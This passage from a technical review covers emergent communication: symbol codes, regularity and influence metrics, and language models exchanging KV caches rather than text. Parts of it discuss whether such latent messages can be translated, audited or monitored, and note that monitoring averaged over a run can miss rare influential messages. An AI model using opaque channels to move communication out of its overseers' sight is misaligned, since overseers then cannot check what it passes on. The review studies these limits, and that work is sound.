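Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for conditions that produce such a code. They replaced photographs with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answering agent saw the object. A questioning agent had a task, such as "colour, then shape", and had to name the object's values for those two attributes. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent a symbol and the answerer replied with one. The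 researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. The three versions of the agents they compared all reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training objects but differed widely on new ones.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% |
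| 3 | 4 | erased between questions | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent two symbols that together identified the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a red filled triangle. The pairs worked like entries in a codebook, which has no entry for a new object.

The questioner had three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer had twelve, enough for one per value, but the agents did not assign them that way. The questioner's first symbol specified both attributes at once (X meant style and shape, in either order), so its second added nothing. The answerer's two symbols together picked out one of 16 possible pairs of values, and the second meant nothing by itself. Two symbols from a list of twelve allow 144 combinations, nine times as many as the agents needed, so they did not need an efficient code.

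Separate words appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer's list to four symbols and also erased its memory after the first question. The answerer then had no way to track the round, so each question and its answer had to make sense without the earlier ones. The questioner sent X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer "1" meant blue after X and triangle after Y, so even here an analyst can't translate it without knowing the question.

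Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so their results don't show whether either change alone would have been enough. The test was also small. The three scores match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 objects and six tasks would give.

Later work supports the claim about vocabulary. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, reviewed about ten years of such experiments and concluded that agents develop compositional codes only if they have fewer symbols than meanings to convey. Periodically resetting the receiver also helps, perhaps because the sender then benefits from a code that is quick to learn. A channel of 64 continuous numbers is far from meeting these conditions, so there is little reason to expect separate, reusable parts in the vectors that two cars exchange.

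### A score for regularity

Kottur and colleagues could read their agents' code from a small table. For larger codes, the most common measure of regularity is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar things have similar messages. The researcher measures the distance between every two things and the distance between their messages, then correlates the two lists of distances. A score of 1 means the two lists rank the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 means the distances are unrelated.

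Two codes can name the same four objects in different ways. The regular code uses "ka" for a red circle, "ki" for a red square, "ma" for a blue circle and "mi" for a blue square. The scrambled code swaps only the words for the squares, so "mi" is the red square and "ki" is the blue square. The distance between two objects is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ.

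| Pair of objects | Object distance | Message distance, regular | Message distance, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the regular code, the two lists of distances are identical and the score is 1. For the scrambled code, let $d_i$ be the object distances and $e_i$ the message distances. Both lists average 4/3, and

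$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}}=\frac{-2/3}{4/3}=-0.5.$$

(Researchers normally correlate ranks instead of raw distances, which gives the same answer here because each list contains only two values.)

There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects, and eight of them score exactly 1. Among those eight, "k" means red in two, blue in two, circle in two and square in two. An analyst can therefore conclude from a perfect score that the code is regular, but not what "k" refers to.

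The score also depends on which attributes the researcher decides to measure. If the red circle and the blue square are large and the other two objects are small, then "k" in the scrambled code always means large, "m" means small, "a" means circle and "i" means square. The scrambled code therefore scores 1 when the researcher measures size and shape instead of colour and shape. Nobody has a definitive list of attributes for photographs.

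Bailey and colleagues describe other problems with the score. It penalises synonyms and free word order, so "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" would lower English's score. In two studies with natural images, it poorly predicted how well agents handled new inputs. It also takes no account of the receiver, so a code could score 1 even if the receiver ignored it.

A code with low topographic similarity can work better than one with a higher score. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on simple pictures of coloured shapes and tested them with 41 candidates. Agents trained to pick the target were right 62 per cent of the time, with a topographic similarity of 0.09. Agents trained to rebuild the picture had a more regular code, with a similarity of 0.34, but were right only 32 per cent of the time. But on handwritten digits, the two kinds of training gave almost the same topographic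 similarity, about 0.36.

### Translating without a single matched pair

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, went beyond scoring codes and tried to translate messages into English sentences. They used unsupervised machine translation, which learns from text in each language without any indication of which sentences correspond. It relies instead on patterns within each language. If English captions often mention giraffes with trees and seldom with skateboards, and a symbol in the other language co-occurs with other symbols in a similar pattern, that symbol may correspond to "giraffe".

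Their system started as a language model trained on English. The researchers then continued its training on the agents' messages, so that it represented both languages with the same kind of internal vectors. Finally, they trained it on two tasks. In back-translation, the system turns a caption into symbols and back into English, then adjusts its weights to bring the result closer to the original caption. It does the same starting from messages. In denoising, it restores sentences in which a program has shuffled, dropped or blanked out some of the words. The researchers never gave the system matched pairs of captions and messages, although both came from the same collection of about 117,000 photographs.

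Each message was six symbols from a list of 64. The sender saw only the target, and the receiver had to find it among ten pictures. The four games differed in how the researchers chose the nine wrong pictures. In the Random game, the wrong pictures could show anything. In the Inter-category game, they each came from a different category, and none shared the target's category. In the Supercategory game, they came from the same broad group as the target, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe. In the Category game, they came from the target's own category, so the agents had to tell one picture of a giraffe from others.

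To score the translations, the researchers compared each with five human-written captions of the target and kept the best result. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The CLIP score is a model's rating of how well a text fits a picture. The human-written captions had a CLIP score of 0.29.

| Game | Receiver correct | Message entropy (bits) | BLEU | CLIP |
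|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Category | 71% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.180 |

Messages from the Supercategory game translated worst. This was not the hardest game for the agents, but it produced the most varied messages. Their entropy was 9.3 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 600 messages, compared with about 110 in the Category game. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. They suggest that in the Category game the agents instead relied on simple features such as camera angle and background, which required fewer and more predictable messages. Translation from English into symbols also scored higher for the Category game, with a BLEU of 39 compared with 15 for Supercategory. Supercategory's last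 place is tentative, since each BLEU figure averages only three trained codes and Supercategory scored less than one point below Random.

The researchers also compared pairs of agents trained on the same game from different random starting points. A picture whose message translated well for one pair was no more likely to translate well for another. They take this to mean that each pair had developed its own code.

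### When plausibility is enough to fix a translation

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) worked out when translation can succeed without matched pairs of sentences. Their translator is given a measure of how plausible any English sentence is, and chooses the mapping from the other language that makes its translations as plausible as possible overall.

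They illustrate this with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and a set of facts in English. Sharks eat sharks and salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysidacea, which are small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". That makes "eog" "salmon" and "bennog" "herring".

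Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh has only two sentences left, which state that siarc eat eog and eog eat bennog. These fit sharks, salmon and herring, but they fit salmon, herring and mysidacea equally well. Every translation under the wrong mapping is still fluent, plausible and true, and hearing the same two Welsh sentences a million times would not show which mapping is right.

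The theory expresses this as a bound on the error rate, which holds with 99 per cent probability when the facts in each language form a random network:

$$\text{error}\le C\left(\frac{\ln n}{d\,\alpha^2}+\sqrt{\frac{r\ln n}{m\,\alpha^2}}\right)$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant. English has names for $n$ things, and the other language has names for $r$ of them. The average number of facts about each thing is $d$, the number of sentences is $m$, and $\alpha$ measures how far the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 to 1. More sentences shrink the second term toward zero but don't change the first. Only more facts about each thing or more agreement reduces the first term, and halving the agreement quadruples it. In a second model, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the translator must also be simple compared with the language, because a sufficiently flexible translator can always find a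 mapping that gives plausible results.

The picture games only partly meet these conditions. The messages and captions have excellent common ground because they concern the same photographs, but the languages are tiny and each message stands alone. The theory's main results also assume that different messages always have different translations and that a correct translation exists, whereas a code that compares brightness might have no equivalent among captions. The Supercategory result, in which the most varied code translated worst, does not contradict the claim that complex languages are easier to translate. Complexity in the theory means how many facts connect the things in a language, which can stay low however many different messages the agents send.

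The ambiguity in the Welsh example probably explains some of the mistakes in the agents' captions. Men and women do much the same things in photographs, so a translator that always swapped "man" and "woman" would produce captions almost as plausible as before. Swapping "red" and "blue" in captions about buses would have the same effect.

### Captions that outrun the message

Mistakes of this kind appear in the examples Levy and colleagues print, which they chose from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores. A woman on a tennis court became "a man", a red and white bus became blue and white, and a dog on a bed became a child. One translation ended with "and a mouse", though the picture had no mouse. The researchers attribute such endings to the system's tendency to write captions of the usual length.

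They also ran the system on Chinese captions to see how it handled a human language, and got a BLEU score of 5.65. They took the similarity to the agents' scores as a reason for confidence. But one Chinese caption about two zebras strolling on grassland came out as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The translation is fluent and the setting is roughly right. Anyone who reads Chinese can see that the animals are wrong, but nobody can read the agents' messages well enough to catch such mistakes in their translations.

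A translator trained on captions can write a plausible caption that the message doesn't support, so we need to know how much of a typical translation comes from the message and how much from what the translator learned about captions in general. Levy and colleagues compared their results with translations of messages from untrained agents, which scored a BLEU of 0.07 and a CLIP score of 0.15. This baseline is too easy to beat. By the researchers' own measure, none of the word sequences in those translations occurred in the training captions, so the output cannot have been much like captions. The baseline therefore doesn't show how well a fluent caption of the wrong picture would score. That score could be well above zero, because many captions contain phrases like "a man standing on a".

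A test with mismatched messages would settle this. The researcher would keep the trained translator, give it the message for a different picture, and score the resulting caption against the original picture. If captions from matched messages scored 9 and those from mismatched messages scored 6, only three points would come from the message. Taking the mismatched message from another picture in the same category would show whether details such as the colour of a bus also come from the message. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this kind of control to written accounts of a language model's internal vectors by swapping the evidence for evidence from a different conversation.

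Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, suggest testing a translator without pictures, by translating a conversation turn by turn and checking whether the English makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. If the translator merely invents plausible sentences, they should make no more sense in the original order than in a shuffled one. This test could work for agents that hold long exchanges, but not for a game with one message per picture, because there is no sequence of turns to shuffle.

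An analyst could also gather all the pictures for which the sender uses one message. If half show a dog on a bed and half show a child on a bed, the pictures support only the reading "something on a bed". Levy and colleagues did part of this for a set of Inter-category agents, using pictures that contained a single kind of object. They sorted the pictures into 12 broad groups, such as animals and vehicles. For about a third of the messages, no group made up more than half of the pictures. Only 23 per cent of the messages had one group that made up more than nine tenths. Most of these messages are used far too broadly to justify a caption that names a yellow fire hydrant.

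Levy and colleagues suggest another check for future work: translate a message into English and back into symbols, then have the receiver play the game with the result. If the receiver still picks the right picture, the English must have preserved what the receiver needs. That would be useful evidence, but it would not show that the English is correct. A system that always turned the zebra message into "elephants", and "elephants" back into the zebra message, would pass the check.

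## Matrix games in which messages carry information that nobody uses

In the picture-guessing games, a receiver could succeed only by using the sender's message, so a high score proved that it was doing so. Many agents can succeed in other ways. For example, a car that can see the road may drive well even if it ignores the messages it receives. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) used a very simple game to show that such agents can appear to communicate when they are hardly communicating.

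### The game

Two agents each choose action A or B at the same time. A payoff table lists what each earns for each combination. For example, the first agent might earn 2 and the second 1 if both play A, the reverse if both play B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both want to agree, but they prefer different agreements, so a believable announcement of "A" would help the first agent.

Before acting, one agent sends one of four symbols. The other agent sees it and replies with a symbol. Sending a symbol carries no penalty and doesn't commit either agent to an action. Both agents see both sets of payoffs, and neither remembers earlier rounds. Lowe and colleagues also ran a version with four actions and six symbols, and another with eight actions and ten symbols.

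Each agent was a small neural network. Two shared layers processed the payoffs and any symbols received, then fed one output layer that chose the symbol and another that chose the action. The training method, REINFORCE, adjusted both symbol and action choices by making a choice more likely after a better reward than the agent expected and less likely after a worse one.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Each agent settled on one action, or cycled between actions if one agent's gain was the other's loss. The researchers suggest that adapting to the other agent's habits was easier than developing a code. They then drew new random payoffs for every round to make habits less useful.

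### Symbols that predict the sender's action

With random payoffs, the symbols began to look meaningful. In a sample that the researchers plotted, one agent's symbol clearly indicated which action it was about to take. They measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between the sender's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC=\sum_a\sum_m p(a,m)\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

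Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of rounds in which the sender sends $m$ and then takes action $a$. The score is zero if the message and the action are unrelated. With two equally common actions, it can reach $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Lowe and colleagues' agents scored about 0.2 in the two-action game, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols.

Speaker consistency measures positive signalling, which for Lowe and colleagues includes messages that depend on either the sender's actions or its observations. A high score means someone who saw only the messages could predict the sender's actions better than someone who saw nothing. A low score doesn't rule out signalling, because the sender might instead be reporting something it saw or did earlier.

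The measure comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which scaled it differently. The same paper introduced instantaneous coordination, which uses the same formula except that $a$ is the receiver's next action instead of the sender's. Instantaneous coordination can be high even when the receiver ignores every message, although it looks like a measure of listening.

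Suppose that in half the rounds both agents earn 1 if both play A, and in the other half they earn 1 if both play B. Both agents can see which kind of round it is, and both always choose correctly. The sender's symbol matches its action 96 per cent of the time, and the receiver ignores the symbol.

| | Both play A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 48% | 2% |
| Symbol 2 | 2% | 48% |

Speaker consistency is high:

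$$2(0.48)\ln\frac{0.48}{0.5\times0.5}+2(0.02)\ln\frac{0.02}{0.5\times0.5}\approx0.626-0.101=0.525$$

Instantaneous coordination is also 0.525, because the receiver always takes the same action as the sender. The symbol and the receiver's action are related only because both depend on the payoffs. High instantaneous coordination is therefore not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues list it as such.

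Instantaneous coordination can also fail to detect listening, as Lowe and colleagues point out. Suppose the sender picks its action at random and announces it truthfully. The receiver is rewarded for matching that action in half the rounds and for choosing the opposite one in the other half. A receiver that uses every announcement perfectly will play each action half the time after each symbol. Instantaneous coordination is therefore zero, because it pools all the rounds.

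### Changing the message

Lowe and colleagues' alternative is the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The researcher takes a single round, keeps everything else the receiver sees fixed, and delivers each possible symbol in turn. Let $\pi(a\mid o,m)$ be the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ when it observes $o$ and receives $m$. Then

$$CIC(o)=\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)},\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_m p(m)\,\pi(a\mid o,m),$$

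where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m$ in that round. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the receiver's behaviour after one symbol and its average behaviour across all the symbols. The researcher then averages CIC over many rounds.

For the agents in the table, take a round that rewards A. The receiver plays A with probability 1 after either symbol, so its average is also 1 and the inner sum is $1\times\ln(1/1)=0$. Rounds that reward B work the same way, so CIC is zero although speaker consistency is 0.525. By contrast, if a receiver played A 90 per cent of the time after symbol 1 and 10 per cent after symbol 2, and both symbols were equally likely, CIC would be

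$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37.$$

The receiver that sometimes matched the sender and sometimes did the opposite would score $\ln 2$, the maximum, because CIC examines each round separately.

Lowe and colleagues measured CIC in their trained agents and found it within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of two-action games, 98 per cent of four-action games and 99.9 per cent of eight-action games. (In their published figures, the minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of zero. For the two-action game it is 1.386, and the average CIC was 1.408.) So the receivers almost always ignored the symbols, though in about a tenth of the two-action games a symbol made some difference. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) later adapted these measures to language models.

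### Where the correlation came from

It is puzzling that the symbols were informative if no agent was using them. To test whether communication contributed to this, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents and replaced each symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the symbols an agent sent could not affect the rewards. The table shows the speaker consistency of the agents' symbols before they were replaced.

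| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Symbols replaced at random | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Symbol output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Replacing the symbols made no clear difference. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to the agent choosing its symbol and action from the same internal vector. For the agent to choose actions well, the shared layers must produce clearly different vectors before A and before B. The symbol output receives those vectors too, so it will tend to produce different symbols even if its weights are random.

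For instance, suppose the last shared layer produces +1 before action A and −1 before action B, and the random weights are 0.7 for symbol 1 and −0.2 for symbol 2. Before A, the symbols score 0.7 and −0.2, which the network converts into a 71 per cent chance of sending symbol 1. Before B, the scores change sign and symbol 2 has the 71 per cent chance. The symbol therefore predicts the action, although training has not changed the random weights.

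Two other results support this account. Agents whose symbol output received no training had nearly the same speaker consistency as the others. Using separate networks for symbols and actions removed most of that consistency. Lowe and colleagues write that it "completely disappears", but about a quarter remained in the four-action game. The results were similar when they gave the agents a memory of five rounds and used a different training algorithm.

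To find out why the receivers ignored the information available in the messages, the researchers trained small networks to predict an opponent's action from what an agent could see. Leaving out the opponent's symbol hardly reduced the networks' accuracy. Each agent already saw both sets of payoffs, so it could learn little from the symbol that it couldn't work out for itself.

That limits how far the result extends, because agents that see different things, like Sukhbaatar and colleagues' cars, have much more reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues claim only that the failure could occur wherever an agent produces its messages and actions from shared layers, as many do, not that it is common. In CommNet the message is the agent's internal vector, so it would probably vary with the agent's next move even if no other agent used it. The fall in collisions is therefore much better evidence of communication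 than the clusters that Sukhbaatar and colleagues found in their cars' vectors, which are weak evidence by themselves.

Simpler checks on the receiver can mislead too. Lowe and colleagues found that the weights connecting the symbols to the receiver's network were about as large as those for the payoffs, even though the symbols had almost no effect. Another common check is to switch the channel off after training and see whether the agents do worse, but they might do worse only because the network was never trained on an input of all zeros.

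Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, then comparing their rewards. Lazaridou and Baroni note that a channel also adds capacity to the network, which could help it learn even if the agents don't communicate. Replacing the symbols with random ones during training is a better comparison because it keeps the networks the same size.

### Influence without a translation

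A high CIC shows that the symbol affects what the receiver does next, but not what the symbol means. As with Revere's lanterns, two agents could swap the roles of symbols 1 and 2 without changing the score. The symbol might not even carry information about the sender. A receiver that always plays A after symbol 1 and B after symbol 2 has the highest possible CIC even if the sender picks its symbols by tossing a coin and ignores the result when choosing its own action. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which replaces learned symbols in a similar way, states that such a test "does not establish that the learned symbol has a human-interpretable meaning".

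Messages can also influence a listener's actions without being useful. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded listeners for letting messages affect their actions, but warned that most ways of doing this make performance worse. They used the reward only to get agents to start using the channel, after which ordinary training could find a helpful code.

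Jaques and colleagues were more optimistic. They rewarded speakers for influencing other agents, using a measure much like CIC, in two games about gathering apples. In one, apples grew only if agents also cleaned a river, and in the other, apples grew back slowly if agents picked too many. Jaques and colleagues argued that influence through messages must be helpful, because the listeners' actions were trained only on the listeners' own rewards and they could ignore useless messages. Agents that were influenced more often earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other. But these figures compare 100 training runs with different settings, and good settings could have improved both listening and apple-picking.

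They also found that influence was rare. It exceeded its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, and symbols were strongly related to listeners' actions only in those steps. Someone monitoring the agents by averaging over a whole run could easily miss a message that had a large effect only once.

### Effects that arrive later

Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC only for the receiver's next action. If one car tells another to turn left at the third junction, the message may not change the receiving car's next move, in which case it scores zero even though it will change the route. The same problem arises when a message takes several symbols and the receiver waits for the last one. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures cannot detect influence in that case.

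Lazaridou and Baroni report that a high CIC is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. "Necessary" is too strong for the one-step version, because Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening covers any change in the receiver's expected course of behaviour, including changes that come much later.

Eccles and colleagues extended the measure to include all earlier messages:

$$CIC(x_t)=H(a_t\mid x'_t)-H(a_t\mid x_t)$$

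Here $x_t$ is everything the receiver has observed, done and been told up to time $t$, and $x'_t$ is the same history without the messages. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the receiver's action. The difference is positive if knowing the messages makes the action easier to predict. To estimate this difference, Eccles and colleagues trained the network to predict the receiver's action with every message replaced by zeros.

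Both versions can miss the influence of messages when the sender is predictable. If the sender always sends symbol 1 in a given situation, the one-step formula gives symbol 2 a weight of zero, so CIC is zero for that situation even if the receiver would have done the opposite on receiving symbol 2. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, avoided this by weighting all replacement symbols equally. They also counted changes in the receiver's next reply, so a message could count as influential before any agent acted on it.

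In their game, one agent held a fruit, the other held two tools, and they exchanged symbols until one of them chose a tool. Without a working channel, agents with no memory chose the better tool 85 per cent of the time, because some tools are good for most fruit. With a working channel, they did so 97 per cent of the time, and the fruit holder's measured influence on the tool holder rose from 0.13 to 5.0. This measure works by replacing symbols, so it misses any information that agents pass through the number of turns they take.

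The result can depend on when in training the researcher measures it. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a guide sent messages to a learner moving through a simulated space. One-step CIC was high early in training and fell as the learner became more confident.

### Codes that change with each game

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) made these definitions more demanding. Under Lowe and colleagues' definition, a receiver is listening if even one message changes its behaviour compared with silence. Under Cope and Schoots' definition, a receiver listens with sensitivity $s$ if its response to the message it received differs from its response to at least $s$ other messages. For example, if a receiver brakes on one of five symbols and drives on after the other four, its sensitivity is 4 when it receives the braking symbol and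 only 1 when it receives any other.

They also define what it means to signal one particular part of the past. Let $V$ be everything the sender has observed and done, and $W$ some part of it. The message $m$ signals $W$ if

$$P(m\mid V)\neq P(m\mid V\setminus W),$$

that is, if $W$ still helps to predict the message once everything else in $V$ is known. This lets an analyst ask whether a symbol depends on a specific earlier event, such as the teacher having paired it with a particular number.

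Cope and Schoots needed that precision because their agents could succeed in two ways. A teacher and a student saw three numbers one at a time, and the teacher sent one of five symbols with each. Then the teacher alone saw one of the numbers again and sent a symbol to help the student name it. The pair could rely on a code fixed during training, or the student could learn a new code from the three examples.

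Agents trained only with copies of themselves memorised a code, so they scored perfectly together but 39 per cent with strangers, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When Cope and Schoots shuffled what the symbols stood for at the start of each training game, agents scored 96 per cent with strangers. Randomly changing 30 per cent of the teacher's symbols and adding training objectives that rewarded sticking to the code in use raised this to 98 per cent.

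In all of these cases, replacing the final symbol would show that the student was listening. To tell a memorised code from a new one, Cope and Schoots also had to change the earlier examples, so they paired the student with an artificial teacher that used a random code in each game. Students trained with shuffled symbols followed the new code almost perfectly. An analyst would therefore need to compile a new dictionary of the symbols these students received in each game.

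## Language models that pass each other caches instead of text

The agents in the matrix games sent symbols that carried information their receivers hardly used. Similarly, when language models pass each other KV caches, a cache may contain everything the sender worked out and still make no difference to the receiver's answer. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested for this by giving receivers messages produced for a different question.

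### Starting from another model's cache

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the system that these tests examined most closely, LatentMAS. *SkillMem* (2026), published in October 2026, still uses it as its base. In the simplest arrangement, four copies of one model work on a question in a chain. Their prompts assign them the roles of planner, critic, refiner and solver, and every prompt includes the question. Only the solver writes any text. The others work like this:

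1. The planner reads its prompt, and each of its layers stores a key and a value for every token.
2. A language model would normally now turn its last hidden state into a word and read that word back in. The planner skips the word and takes the hidden state itself as its next input. Zou and colleagues call these vectors "latent thoughts".
3. The first layer expects word embeddings, which a final hidden state doesn't resemble. A fixed matrix therefore converts each hidden state first. Zou and colleagues calculate it from the model's own weights, so that it turns the output vector for each word into something as close as possible to that word's embedding.
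4. The planner repeats this for a set number of steps, often 40, and each step adds another key and value to every layer.
5. The program places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer. The critic then processes its own prompt as if the planner's prompt and latent thoughts were earlier parts of the same text.
6. The critic adds its own latent thoughts and passes everything on to the refiner, which does the same for the solver.

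*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how the message grows. If $\mathcal M_i$ is what agent $i$ passes on and $\oplus$ means joining end to end, then

$$\mathcal M_i=\mathcal M_{i-1}\oplus\mathcal M_{i,\text{prompt}}\oplus\mathcal M_{i,\text{latent}}.$$

The solver reads this message through attention, the ordinary mechanism by which a language model looks back at earlier text. In each layer, the current token has a query vector $q$, which the model compares with every stored key $k_i$ to decide how much of each value $v_i$ to take in:

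$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. The sum covers the inherited positions as well as the solver's own, so the solver needs no new components to read the message. But an inherited position matters only if its weight $w_i$ is large enough and its value changes what the solver does next.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a variation on this design, called C2C, that connects different models, such as a Qwen and a Llama. Both models read the same input. A small trained network, the fuser, then combines their caches into a correction and adds it to the receiver's cache. A switch for each layer can leave that layer unchanged. Training changes only the fuser, not the language models.

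*KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) sends only some layers of the cache, between models that are identical or adapted from the same original. The sender reads a document and the receiver sees only the question. The method chooses layers in which the question's tokens attend most to the sender's text, with a preference for layers around a chosen depth. With one pair of Llama models and questions that combine facts from several articles, the receiver scored 0.23 out of 1 without help, 0.43 with text messages from the sender, 0.65 with the cache from 70 per cent of the sender's layers, and 0.73 when it read the articles itself. The comparison with text favours the cache, because the sender has to choose what to write without seeing the question, whereas the cache covers the whole document.

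### A receiver that can already read

Two cars trained together can learn almost any code, because training adjusts the receiver to match the sender. None of these three systems retrains the receiver, so a message has to use a representation that the receiver can already process. This rules out most of the codes that two cars could share. For example, if a sender rotated all its keys by 45 degrees, the products $q\cdot k_i$ would change, because the receiver's queries would not rotate with them.

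Experiments confirm that the range of usable messages is narrow. Fu and colleagues found that the caches of two Qwen models of different sizes lay far apart until a trained network converted one into the other's space. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, filled LatentMAS caches with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real ones in each layer. Qwen3-8B then got at most 2 out of 500 answers right in any run on three ordinary benchmarks. With a small Llama model, LatentMAS failed even when its caches were left unaltered. A rescaling step shrank the hidden states about 83-fold before they were fed back into the model, and a single latent step made the output incoherent.

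An analyst can look up the prompt that produced much of a LatentMAS cache, a starting point they don't have with the cars' vectors. In one of Cheng and colleagues' set-ups, the planner contributed 180 positions for its prompt and 40 for its latent thoughts. But the latent thoughts have no source text, and even the prompt's part of the cache can contain information that isn't in the prompt. Fu and colleagues had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 per cent when it had never read the examples, so the vectors stored for the question still held some information about the examples.

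### What the gains were supposed to show

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS in its chain arrangement was on average 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model and 2.8 per cent more accurate than the same team exchanging text. It was also about four times as fast as the text team. In percentage points the accuracy gains are smaller, averaging about 7.7 over a single model and 1.5 over text across their 24 results for Qwen models in this arrangement. Fu and colleagues report gains of 6.4 to 14.2 per cent over individual models and 3.1 to 5.4 per cent over text.

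The system is fast because the intermediate agents write no text. Zou and colleagues attribute its accuracy to the latent thoughts, which they argue are richer than words and reach the next agent without loss. They calculate that latent thoughts could be up to 471 times as efficient as text. The calculation assumes that a hidden state of 5,120 numbers can express 5,120 separate meanings, each present, absent or reversed, in any combination. Like the bit counts for hidden states, the result is a measure of capacity.

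Their theorem about lossless transfer is sound but modest. It shows that a receiver given the cache produces the same output as one that processed the earlier agent's inputs and latent thoughts itself, because the cache stores exactly the keys and values that the receiver would have computed. The theorem would also hold for a receiver whose answer never depended on the cache, so it guarantees only that the information is delivered.

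They also tried replacing the cache with text while keeping the latent thoughts inside each agent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 93.8 to 85.5 per cent. But each agent in this version passed on only the last 128 tokens of its text. Cheng and colleagues point out that the ordinary text team, which had no such limit, scored 92.3 per cent. Cutting the messages short could account for most of the fall.

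Zou and colleagues also ran a "debug mode", in which each agent additionally writes ordinary text from the same prompt and inherited cache. On 100 arithmetic problems, this text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the team's final answer was right and wrong in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. They conclude that the text is a faithful probe of the latent thoughts. However, the text and the latent thoughts are produced separately from the same context, so a confusing question can cause errors in both. In one of their examples, one sentence gives the prices of a doll and a red car. The doll costs the same as three action figures, but the refiner's text and the solver's answer both wrongly add the price of a car. A solver with no cache could have misread that sentence in the same way.

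### Delivering the wrong cache

To test whether the content of the cache matters, Cheng and colleagues changed only the cache and kept the receiver and its prompt the same. Their main control was a mismatched cache, which the same sender had produced for another question in the same batch. Across a batch, the receiver gets the same set of caches, but paired with the wrong questions. Any general benefit of having a cache is the same in both conditions, so a difference in accuracy must come from the pairing. They also tried caches filled with zeros and, on ordinary benchmarks, the random caches described above.

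If mismatching makes no difference, the receiver may not need the content, or the channel may be broken. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver could not do alone. A program invents a registry of four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender sees the registry, but the receiver sees only a question that names one signal word and asks which of four entities, labelled A to D, keeps it. Because the program makes up new words for each test, no model can know the answer from its training.

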